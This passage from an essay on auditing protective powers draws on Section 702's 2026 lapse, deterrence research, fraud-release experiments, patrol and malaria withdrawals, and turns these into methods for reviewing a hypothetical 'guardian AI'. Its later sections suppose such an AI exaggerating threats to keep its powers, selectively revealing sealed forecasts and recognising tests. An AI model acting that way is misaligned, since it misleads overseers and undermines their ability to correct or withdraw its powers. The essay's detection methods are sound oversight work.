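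A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that nobody can independently verify the programme's compliance with the rules, and that the government has deliberately disabled the bodies that oversee it. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the staff take some of their compliance figures from official assessments that the government sent to Congress but has not declassified. The government also withheld a ruling of 17 March 2026 by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises the programme, although the law required it to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the judge had objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans'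 messages without the required approvals. Eight days later the government issued a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% and did not mention the objection.

A programme can breach privacy rules and still be effective. Full boards had also found Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023, so the staff's conclusion doesn't rest only on their own word. The loss of independent members matters more for newer claims, especially those about searches for Americans' communications. The FBI cut these searches by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff say this suggests that reforms deterred unnecessary searches, but they also worry that agents who fear making a mistake are skipping useful ones. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show. An auditor could investigate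 this by checking whether agents in 2025 cases missed leads that a search would have given them.

The public evidence about a more famous success is also incomplete. In August 2024, Austrian police arrested a 19-year-old man on suspicion of planning to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna, and the organisers cancelled all three shows. Police found chemicals and bomb-making equipment at his home. The CIA's deputy director later said that American intelligence had helped the Austrians make arrests. This is good public evidence of a dangerous plan and of American help in stopping it.

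Senator Chuck Grassley cited the plot in June 2026 when he argued for renewing Section 702. But his argument also requires that the intelligence came from Section 702 and that no other legal power could have produced it. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire argues that if a target is important enough for such warnings, the government should have enough evidence for an individual court order. This is plausible for a suspect who is already buying chemicals, but less so for one who has only sent a worrying message. The agencies' dated files would show which description fit the man in this case when the monitoring began, but outsiders can't read them.

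### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had to renew Section 702 by 12 June 2026, and the debate produced several forecasts of what a lapse would do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would be devastating to national security. Supporters warned that the intelligence agencies would be "flying blind", according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes a more cautious forecast from Grassley, who predicted litigation and "a very real possibility" that collection would stop for a time. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union expected no immediate consequences.

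The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) that the repeal was automatic and covered the entire part of FISA that contains Section 702. But the surveillance continued. The programme operates under certifications that the court approves for a year at a time, and the judge who criticised the search filters in March had also approved another year of collection. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, had argued before the lapse that these certifications, and the orders to companies under them, would stay valid until they expired in March 2027. Its liberty and national security director, Elizabeth Goitein, told Michigan Public (2026) that companies still had to comply, and they risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse.

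In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone. His testimony is more credible because he wants Congress to renew the law and so had no obvious reason to play down the damage. By then the sense of urgency had faded. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

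Critics take the months since June as proof that the warnings were scaremongering. They are right about the forecast that collection would stop on expiry. Anyone could check it, and it was wrong. Grassley's forecast is harder to judge because he described a possibility without giving a probability. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, had the more defensible position among supporters of renewal. He told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove.

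The lapse provides almost no evidence about whether Section 702 prevents attacks. Collection continued after the law expired, so a summer without attacks was about as likely as if Congress had renewed the law. Testing what happens without the programme would mean waiting until collection stopped, which would be riskier.

Supporters now base their case on the future, and neither their arguments nor the others made here depend on whether the programme averted past attacks. Clayton argues that companies may stop complying if Congress does not act soon, and Roll Call reported in July that nobody had yet tested in court the theory that collection can continue without the law. Senators John Cornyn and others worry that officials may run out of time to get new orders before March. Goitein replies that existing certifications continue until the court rules on the government's application for new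 ones. Congress also has a political reason to hurry or to wait. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the programme, predicting that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

### Wars that did not happen

When police break up a plot, they usually have suspects to question. But if a threat of retaliation persuades a government not to invade its neighbour, the only direct evidence is in the records of that government's private discussions, which it may never release.

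In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed the cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another and a third threatened to retaliate. Their list also happened to contain 54 cases. They counted 31 of these (57%) as successes for deterrence and used the whole list to study which conditions made threats effective.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the histories of the same cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990). They counted a case as a test of deterrence only if they found evidence that the supposed attacker had seriously intended to use force and that the defender had tried to prevent it with a threat. They accepted about ten of the 54. In most of the others, they found no good evidence of a planned attack or of an attempt to deter one. In a few, the "defender" was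 trying to force the other side to give something up or to reverse something it had already done.

Huth and Russett replied later that year in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defending their reading of the histories and objecting that their critics had defined deterrence too narrowly. A government that has not decided whether to attack is the kind that a threat might influence, so it makes little sense to demand proof of a firm intention. They also argued that a study of many cases with explicit rules lets other researchers check and correct the coding, as Lebow and Stein had just done.

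Lebow and Stein's rule would discard a threat that worked so early that the attacker never formed a plan, which may be when deterrence is most effective. Huth and Russett's rule, however, can count a bluff as a war averted. Lebow and Stein's stricter rule also leaves only about ten cases, so moving one from success to failure would change the success rate by about ten percentage points, compared with two for the full list. This makes it much harder to learn which threats work.

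The dispute is largely about what to do when evidence of intention is missing. Suppose reviewers go through the guardian's ten files and find three groups that clearly meant to attack, two that clearly did not, and five whose intentions nobody can establish. The reviewers would count eight real threats if they presumed that a group with dangerous material meant to use it, but only three if they required proof. They could reach either count honestly, and the guardian or its opponents could pick whichever suited them after seeing the files. Reviewers can prevent this by choosing a rule before they open the files, or by reporting the result as "between three and eight".

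### Terms for an audit of the ten warnings

The board's work on telephone records suggests that reviewers should also secure access to the original files in advance, because outsiders can leave too many cases undecided. In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), Peter Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation used court records and news reports to study 225 people whom they linked to terrorism in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. They could trace the start of at most 1.8% of the investigations to the telephone records and 4.4% to Section 702 surveillance. But in 28% of the cases the public record did not show what had started the investigation, so the true shares could be larger.

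That study had an advantage over the NSA's list, however, because the researchers chose the cases, whereas the NSA had collected its own successes. Reviewers of a guardian AI could begin with every known threat from the term, including those that the police found without the guardian and those that everyone missed at the time. They would then see how often the guardian's powers made the difference, not just that they sometimes did.

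The files, like sub-forecasts, must also date from before the outcome. A log that the guardian can't alter would show when the guardian first noticed the group, how confident it was, and which source it relied on. Reviewers could use the log to tell whether another agency already knew, provided they could read that agency's files too.

Reviewers can't fully determine from a file whether a group would have gone ahead, since its members may not have known themselves. Reviewers would also find it hard to judge what other agencies would have found, because those agencies may have stopped looking once the guardian took over. An audit of interceptions also leaves out deterrence, so it could make a useful power look unnecessary.

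Early action makes claimed successes even harder to judge. Zazi's intentions are clear largely because he had time to make explosives and drive to New York before anyone stopped him. If the guardian had sent police to his door after his first message, far fewer people would have been at risk, but the file would contain little more than a question about chemistry. Reviewers who gave credit only for well-documented plots would therefore reward a guardian for letting plots develop. If they also gave credit for poorly documented ones, they would have to accept more of the guardian's claims on trust.

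## What does withdrawing protection in stages reveal, and at what cost?

When a guardian AI ends a threat early, the case record contains little evidence, because nobody saw what the threat would have become. Reviewers can get stronger evidence by withholding some of the protection and watching whether the predicted harm appears. In a staged withdrawal, they reduce protection step by step and restore it if harm follows.

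There are several ways to withdraw protection. The guardian could let through a small random sample of the shipments it flags as suspicious. Reviewers could keep a standing holdout, a randomly chosen group of ports or laboratories that goes without the guardian's protection. They could also end its powers region by region, in random order, and compare the regions that have lost protection with those that still have it. Or the law could make the powers expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Expiry is the weakest test because everyone loses protection on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Protection may even continue after the powers expire, as it did when Section 702 lapsed in 2026.

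### Letting suspicious payments through

Stripe, a company that processes online payments, blocks payments that its software rates as probable fraud. Cardholders usually dispute a fraudulent payment within a couple of months if it gets through, but when the software blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a recent AI fraud detector, where blocking a legitimate payment hides the evidence that the block was a mistake.

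In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's methods, Michael Manapat first describes a simple method in which the software lets through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose it flags 10,000 payments and releases 500, of which 300 prove fraudulent. About 60% of the alarms were therefore real, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At that rate, by blocking the other 9,500 payments, the software averted about 5,700 frauds and turned away about 3,800 honest customers. To get this estimate, the company let through 300 frauds it could have stopped. The estimate depends only on the releases being random, not on the software's own scores or any theory of how criminals behave.

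Without such an estimate, an accurate statistic can mislead. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the second figure includes blocked attempts, a million payments would contain about 1,000 frauds, and the system would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

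The protector benefits from the releases too. Manapat describes a fraud model that performed much worse when engineers retrained it a year later, because the earlier version had blocked most of the fraud the new one would have been trained on. Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can similarly form a false picture of fraud, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). The paper recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection.

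Stripe can reduce the cost by releasing more of the borderline payments and very few of those that look certain to be fraudulent. Manapat compares this to a monthly budget for deliberately incurred fraud, which the company should spend where it is least sure of the answer. Suppose the 10,000 flagged payments consist of 5,000 borderline ones, 40% of them fraudulent, and 5,000 high-scoring ones, 80% of them fraudulent. Both of these rules release 500 payments:

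| Release rule | Frauds let through | Margin of error for borderline payments | Margin of error for high-scoring payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all flagged payments | 300 | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 9% of borderline and 1% of high-scoring payments | 220 | 4.5 points | 11.1 points |

The second rule lets through fewer frauds and gives a better estimate for borderline payments, but it tests the alarms with the highest scores least often. That suits Stripe, which has no reason to inflate its own scores. But if higher scores also lowered the odds of release for a guardian AI seeking renewal, it could avoid testing by exaggerating threats. Reviewers would do better to set the odds themselves, based on how much harm a mistaken release could do.

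Very low odds of release also make the results unstable. A payment released with odds of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat reports that single payments like this made Stripe's estimates jump. A fraudster may also try a card ten times in a row. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, the fraudster would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through, and the attempts would not be independent evidence. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session.

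Random release measures how many alarms are real while blocking continues. It doesn't show how many more people would attempt fraud if blocking stopped, so it leaves out deterrence. It can also count a fraud as averted when the criminal moved on to another company's customers.

### How large a holdout should be

Protectors who rely on risk estimates have to keep them up to date, and data from protected people understates the risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose solving this with a holdout, which in a hospital would be a group of patients whose doctors treat them without seeing the risk score. A larger holdout leaves more people without the benefit of the score, but it makes the next version of the score more accurate for everyone else. The total cost is:

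cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number in the holdout, and k₁ is the average harm to a patient in the holdout. k₂(n) is the average harm to each of the other patients, which falls as n grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Under these conditions, total harm is lowest when the holdout includes some patients but not all.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that the cost of a well-designed holdout can grow much more slowly than the population. Suppose the hospital updates its score u times a year and holds out n patients for each update. Leaving out constants, the yearly cost above that of a perfect score is:

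cost ≈ un + N/n + N/u

The first term is the number of patients who go without the score. The second is the loss from estimating risk with a small sample, and the third is the loss from using old estimates while the true risks change. The sum is lowest when u and n both equal the cube root of N, which makes each term N^(2/3). With a million patients a year, the hospital would make 100 updates with 100 patients each, leaving out 1% of patients. With a billion, it would make 1,000 updates with 1,000 patients each, leaving out 0.1%, and the total loss would be only 100 times larger.

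Without a holdout, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. Whether the hospital keeps an outdated score or retrains it on treated patients, the error persists however many patients there are. The proof assumes that risks change gradually, patients are independent and estimates keep improving with more data. Few hospitals could update a score 100 times a year. On a fixed schedule, the cost of outdated estimates again grows with the population, though the holdout still does better than the alternatives.

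In a more realistic example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gives a best holdout size of 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and another gives 13,313. The expected number of cases is almost the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little. Women in the holdout would still receive ordinary care. On the paper's rounded figures, their risk would be about 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for the others, or roughly 20 extra cases.

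A guardian AI's reviewers could likewise leave the ordinary police in place and withhold only the guardian. That would make a holdout much less dangerous, and it would show what the guardian adds, which is what matters for renewal. But the favourable arithmetic applies to large numbers of similar cases, not to ten grave warnings.

### Removing patrols in Kansas City

Most withdrawals of protection affect whole districts or countries, not randomly chosen individuals. One of the best known began in Kansas City, Missouri, where police officers doubted whether patrolling in marked cars prevented crime. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the department chose 15 police beats with about 148,000 residents and put them in groups of three with similar crime, calls for service, income and other characteristics. In each group, one beat lost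 its routine patrols, so that officers entered it only to answer calls, another kept its usual single car, and the third received two to three times the usual patrols.

The first attempt, in July 1972, broke down within weeks because the department had too few officers and some of them ignored the rules. It restarted in October and ran for a year. Kelling and colleagues found no significant effect on burglary, robbery, car theft, vandalism, residents' fear of crime or police response times. The police chief concluded that routine patrol in marked cars had little value in preventing crime. But the researchers noted that officers had remained available in every beat, and cautioned that the results did not automatically justify a smaller force.

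Critics doubt that the experiment could have detected an effect. According to *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1992), reported outdoor robberies rose by an average of 300% in the beats that lost patrols, but this was not statistically significant because the difference was less than one robbery a month. If losing patrols caused the rise, patrols had been preventing three-quarters of outdoor robberies. With only 15 beats, the experiment could not distinguish that from patrols preventing none.

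The withdrawal may also have been smaller than it looked. The operations researcher Richard Larson argued that cars answering calls gave the "no patrol" beats almost as much police presence as the ordinary ones. Barbara Risman disputed his method, and Larson defended it in *Critiquing Critiques* (1982). Nobody could check who was right, because the experiment had not independently measured how much time police cars spent in each beat.

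Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the original crime data in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* and found signs that patrol modestly reduces crime. They compared only the beats with extra patrols and those with normal ones, excluding the beats without patrols because of the doubts about whether patrols had really been withdrawn. Their result therefore concerns adding protection. The experiment's evidence about removing it is too weak to support either side.

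Removing a service from hospital wards at different times, in random order, is a better way to test a withdrawal, because researchers can compare each ward with its own past and with wards that have not yet changed. Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, used this design, called a stepped wedge, to study the removal of weekend physiotherapy, occupational therapy and social work from 12 wards in Melbourne. A second trial brought weekend services back. Sheikh (2017), in *Decommissioning care*, calls the study the first published example of a trial that removes and reinstates a service in this way.

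The Melbourne trials also used a non-inferiority test. Researchers choose in advance how much worse an outcome may become, and declare the withdrawal safe only if the data rule out anything worse. In Kansas City, a test of whether the data ruled out a doubling of robberies would have been inconclusive, which describes the data more fairly than "no effect". Reviewers of a guardian AI should insist on the same standard, because a small or badly run withdrawal will otherwise make any protector look unnecessary.

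Suddenly withdrawing all policing has had much larger effects. Sherman and Weisburd report that burglaries rose 13-fold and bank robberies 50-fold during the Montreal police strike of 1969. When the Nazis arrested the entire Copenhagen police force during the Second World War, robberies and property crimes rose tenfold. These cases show that having a police force prevents a great deal of crime, but not how much one patrol car adds. A guardian AI could conflate the two in its own favour, citing the harm that would follow from losing all protection as a reason to keep each of its powers.

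### Malaria and a court-ordered release

In public health, harm has returned many times after protection ended. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) found 75 occasions in 61 countries when malaria rose again after control measures had suppressed it. Their sources attributed 68 of these resurgences (91%) at least partly to weaker control. In 17 cases the authorities had deliberately stopped control measures, often because they had planned only a temporary trial.

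Spraying houses with insecticide helped Sri Lanka cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The country stopped spraying in 1964, and by 1969 cases had risen to 538,000. In Zanzibar, spraying had reduced the share of people infected from 76% to below 5% when the president suspended it because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". Six years later, the share was 54% on the main island. Some foreign donors withdrew because the programmes had worked. Foreign support for Thailand's programme ended in 1970, after the share of positive blood tests had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years, that share had risen to 8%.

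The 91% figure is the share of resurgences that followed weaker control, not the chance that weaker control leads to a resurgence. Cohen and colleagues searched for resurgences, so they would have missed places where control weakened and nothing happened. They do point out that only four of the 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria later appeared among the resurgences. The evidence about causes is also thin, since only 16% of the explanations they collected came with a detailed analysis. In Sri Lanka, for example, people were also moving around more for mining and farming. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* found no completed randomised trial of withdrawing mosquito control.

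Even so, the main conclusion is credible, because malaria has repeatedly risen when protection stopped and fallen when it resumed. In Garki, Nigeria, the share of people infected rose from under 5% back to about 50% after a trial ended. Madagascar regained control when it started spraying again, and *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports the same for Uganda. An unrelated change might coincide with one withdrawal, but it is unlikely to reverse each time spraying stops or resumes. A known mechanism also explains the pattern, because spraying suppresses transmission without removing the conditions that allow it. When spraying stops, the disease returns to the level those conditions support.

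The opposite happened in New York in 1966, when a Supreme Court ruling in the case of a patient named Baxstrom led the state to move 967 patients from two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. According to Steadman, who studied them afterwards, these patients had ranked among the most dangerous. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* found that only 26 went back to a secure hospital over the next four years. By then, 27% were living in the community and only 3% were in prison or a secure hospital, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972).

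The ruling worked like Stripe's random release, but applied to everyone. Doctors could not hold back the patients they feared most, so the results included those patients as well as the ones who seemed safe. The results suggest that nearly all of these patients could have lived outside a secure hospital. They don't show that the patients would have been harmless if free, because about half were still in ordinary mental hospitals and 14% had died.

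### When a quiet withdrawal misleads

Malaria and payment fraud are common enough for a withdrawal to reveal them. Suppose instead that each unprotected region has a 1% chance of an attack per year. The probability of seeing at least one attack over m region-years is:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − 0.99^m

If the threat is real, the chance of seeing harm at least once reaches 95% after about 300 region-years without protection, which could mean 300 regions for one year or one region for 300 years. If reviewers withdrew protection from one region for five years, they would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing even if the threat were real. A reviewer who began with a 50% belief that the threat was real, and then saw nothing, would finish at 49%.

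A rarer threat takes longer to test, but the expected harm is the same. At a 0.1% yearly chance of attack, the test needs about 3,000 region-years. In both cases, about three attacks are expected if the test runs to the end. Reviewers can reduce this to about one by restoring protection everywhere as soon as the first attack occurs, provided that the attacks don't come together. The test also requires the regions to face separate dangers. If a single group is planning all the attacks, observing 300 regions for a year may provide little more evidence than observing one.

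A guardian that claims harm is nearly certain without its protection is easy to test, because a single unprotected case that passes without harm counts heavily against the claim. But reviewers can run that test only if they are willing to suffer the harm if the guardian is right.

Even a large withdrawal can mislead if the harm takes time to develop. Sri Lanka recorded just 150 malaria cases in the year it stopped spraying, so a review that December would have found almost nothing wrong. Deterrence can also linger. In a Minneapolis experiment, Sherman and Weisburd found that extra patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 13%, and that the effect lasted six weeks after police cut the patrols back. Anyone who judged that cut after a month would have concluded the extra patrols had been unnecessary.

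Other people may also fill the gap. Shops can hire guards, and local police may work harder when they know the guardian AI has gone. The guardian was unnecessary if they could keep this up permanently at a reasonable cost, but if they could manage it only for the length of a trial, the result would not last.

Attackers who learn of the gap in protection can bias the result in either direction. They may rush to the unprotected region, which makes the guardian look more valuable than it would be if protection ended everywhere. A more patient group would wait until the trial ended, hoping that a lack of attacks would lead reviewers to abolish the guardian. Mosquitoes cannot change their behavior to influence a trial, which is one reason withdrawals are better evidence about diseases than about enemies.

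### Tests that keep most of the protection

If a single event would be irreversible, as with an engineered pandemic, reviewers should not withdraw protection to find out whether the threat is real. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their argument, which assumes that the harm from leaving one person out is finite. They say that where leaving out even one person is unacceptable, people must accept less accurate estimates. Reviewers then need substitutes for withdrawal that put fewer people at risk.

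Reviewers can begin by removing the least essential powers. If a guardian can monitor, seize and shut things down, reviewers could first require a judge's approval to shut down a business, while letting the guardian continue to monitor. It could then still raise the alarm if a threat developed. This mainly tests the power that was removed, so if no harm follows, reviewers learn little about the others. They learn more if the guardian has to forecast the effect of each loss. If it wrongly predicts disaster from losing a minor power, reviewers have a reason to discount its other predictions.

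Staged attacks can measure how well the protection works. Suppose a separate team stages 50 harmless plots and the guardian stops 48. Reviewers could then estimate that it stops between about 86% and 99% of plots like these, without relying on the guardian's own estimate. They could also set up 50 innocent laboratories that look slightly suspicious and count how often the guardian mistakes them for threats. Neither exercise can show how many real attackers exist, and both depend on how realistic the team's imitations are.

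Reviewers can test some hazards on an isolated copy of the system at risk, much as engineers tested for the Y2K bug by setting computer clocks forward. They could attack a copy of a power grid's control software, with the guardian switched off, and see how far the damage spread. This could show that the grid is vulnerable and that an attack would be serious, but not whether anyone intended to attack. The method would not work for an epidemic, because nobody can make a realistic copy of a population.

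A protector can also record its warnings without acting on them, which is known as "shadow mode". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a test of a model that predicts who will become homeless. The researchers listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk and left decisions about rental assistance to the existing system. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system missed.

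Shadow mode works best before a protector receives a new power, because people lose no existing protection. It would suit a guardian AI that asked to extend its monitoring to a new kind of crime. For grave threats, though, a reviewer would have to read a warning of mass death and do nothing, which no reviewer could defend.

### Who decides, and who bears the risk

Whoever chooses the time and place of a withdrawal can influence the result. A guardian would prefer a dangerous region in a bad year, and its opponents would prefer a safe one. Letting outside events determine the timing is no better. American aid had supplied the insecticide that helped India reduce malaria to about 100,000 cases by 1965. When the commitment ended, India could not obtain enough insecticide, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. The date of the withdrawal had depended on the donor's budget, and there was no plan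 for the disease's return. An independent body should therefore choose the regions and dates at random, and the resources to restore protection should be in place before the withdrawal begins.

The same body should set the rule for stopping. In Kansas City, the department checked crime figures every week and agreed to suspend the experiment if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols. It never had to. But people can disagree about what counts as "noticeably", and frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Checking five beats every week for a year makes 260 checks. If chance alone would trigger the rule in 1% of them, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Reviewers should set a numerical limit that takes the number of checks into account, and they should restore protection at once if an attack does irreparable damage, regardless of the statistics.

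Some Kansas City officers objected that the experiment would be tampering with citizens' lives and property. The objection is serious because the people who lose protection take a risk mainly for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing a holdout can also be unethical, because it leaves everyone depending on estimates that nobody can correct. Their argument is convincing when the added risk is small and ordinary care continues, as in the pre-eclampsia example, but much weaker when the people left out could die in large numbers.

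Protection can also harm people, which strengthens the case for testing it. In Stripe's hypothetical example, releasing 500 payments let through 300 frauds, but also 200 payments from honest customers who would otherwise have been refused. Nearly all of the Baxstrom patients turned out not to have needed the secure hospitals where they had spent time. A guardian AI that raids innocent laboratories does similar harm, and withdrawing its protection spares some of the people it would have wronged.

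The ethical problem is smallest when there is not enough protection for everyone. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial at a mental health centre that could offer extra help to only some of the people at risk of going to jail. The researchers chose at random who would be eligible for the extra help, and the rest kept the existing help. If a guardian AI can inspect only a tenth of suspicious shipments, choosing at random among equally suspicious ones provides a comparison group without taking protection away from anybody.

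When reviewers remove protection that people already have, residents have a right to know so that they can object, take precautions or leave, but an announcement also informs attackers and makes the test less reliable. One compromise is to publish the lottery's rules, odds and limit on harm in advance, so that the public or its representatives can approve it, and to name the selected regions only after protection has returned. Residents there would have consented to a chance of exposure without knowing when they were exposed. That may be acceptable for fraud or burglary, where reviewers can compensate the victims, but it would be very hard to justify for a threat to residents' lives.

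## What changes when the protector is an AI?

When withdrawing protection is too dangerous, reviewers have to judge a guardian mostly by questioning it and reading what it writes. They would do the same with a police force or a health agency, but an AI makes some of this work harder and some of it easier.

### What reviewers lose

Reviewers of older protectors could usually follow the argument. Nuclear regulators keep their own risk models, and the board that examined the NSA's telephone records could read and understand the agencies' files. A guardian AI may know more biology than any of its reviewers. If it reports that a genetic change would make a pathogen spread faster, and the best human experts can't tell whether that's true, a clear explanation doesn't settle the matter, because it can be persuasive and still wrong. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best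 human forecasters* notes that AI forecasters can set out their reasoning, which helps to persuade decision-makers.

The guardian would also hold most of the evidence. When police break up a plot, lawyers, witnesses and other agencies usually have some of the facts. If a guardian handles a case from the first intercepted message to the raid, nobody else may have a record of it. The guardian also writes the assessment on which its renewal depends. Y2K consultants had a similar conflict of interest, but their customers could ask another firm, and there may be no other guardian to ask.

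An AI protector's track record may also belong to a different system, because developers often replace their models, sometimes within months. If five successive versions of the protector made 1,000 checkable forecasts between them, the current version may have made only 200, and reviewers would have to decide how much the other 800 still count. They can test the current version on the old questions, provided its training data didn't include the answers.

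### Sealed forecasts and separate copies

A guardian AI can record every forecast with its date, evidence and reasons, which few human experts would tolerate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is already close to this. It shows probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting firms (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) beside those of experts and the public, and marks which questions have since changed status.

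Publishing a forecast about a plot would warn the plotters, so the guardian can instead run the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short code, and give reviewers only the code. Once the danger has passed, it releases the text and reviewers repeat the calculation. If anyone has altered even one digit, the codes won't match. The text needs to include a long random string, or an outsider could compute the code for every probability from 0% to 100% and see which one matches.

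A guardian that seals its forecasts can still choose which ones to open. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a guardian that sealed every set could later open only the one that proved entirely correct. Reviewers can prevent this by keeping a register with one entry per question and opening every entry on a fixed date.

Reviewers can also question copies of the guardian separately. Forecasting firms already wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of past data and run the same question again with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times. Suppose reviewers give several copies the evidence from the laboratory case and tell them the answer will decide whether the guardian keeps its powers. They give other copies the same evidence but present it as a routine exercise in hospital planning. If the first group gives an average chance of 90% for a million deaths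 and the second gives 30%, the prospect of renewal is influencing the forecast.

Police question two suspects separately so that neither knows what the other will say. Copies of one AI reason alike, so they could tell the same false story without communicating, and they might recognise the questioning as a test. Separate questioning can therefore expose a protector whose judgement shifts with the stakes, but not one that exaggerates threats in every setting.

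### How well AI systems forecast

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on the forecasting website Metaculus, which also compares bots with professional forecasters more directly in FutureEval. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small that spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

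The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from separate questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting firms, is slightly more cautious, comparing the tournament wins to exhibition results. Still, reviewers can reasonably assume that a guardian AI would be at least as good as the best human forecasters on questions of this type.

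All these results are comparisons between forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that comparison is necessary because a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster who predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow is right every time. Once a guardian forecasts better than everyone else, comparison shows only that it is the best available, not how much better a forecaster could have done.

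The questions also differ from those a guardian faces. Typical questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. They had public answers within months, and the forecast did not affect the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists four kinds of question on which AI skill is still uncertain: conditional forecasts, causal forecasts, forecasts of AI progress and long-range forecasts. A guardian's claim that harm will follow "unless I act" is causal, and some of the guardian's claims would fit all four categories.

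About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Causal questions are even harder, because a quiet period after the guardian's powers end may only mean that reviewers ended them when the threat had already faded. To isolate the effect of the decision, a forecaster must hold the other relevant conditions fixed. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to consider but manageable for an AI.

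The institute has found a way to score such forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe what would have happened. Reviewers could use the same method on a guardian. They could put a copy of it in charge of a simulated city, ask how much harm would follow without protection, and then replay the game without protection to check the answer. It would be a bad sign if the copy greatly overstated the danger. If it judged the danger correctly, it would have shown that it can reason about counterfactuals, though only in a world with fixed rules, and it might have done so only because it knew that no real powers were at stake.

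### Looking for contradictions

Reviewers can find some errors without knowing any outcomes, by asking related questions and looking for answers that can't all be true. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for cases where nobody can check whether an AI's answers are correct. In their tests, a very strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, forecast that sporting records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

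Probabilities have to obey similar rules. An attack by June can't be more likely than an attack by December, and the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose one copy of the guardian puts the chance of an attack on the power grid this winter at 30%, while another copy with the same evidence puts the chance of no attack at 85%, for a total of 115%. Someone could sell the guardian a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if an attack comes and an 85-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.15, pay out $1 and keep 15 cents whatever happened.

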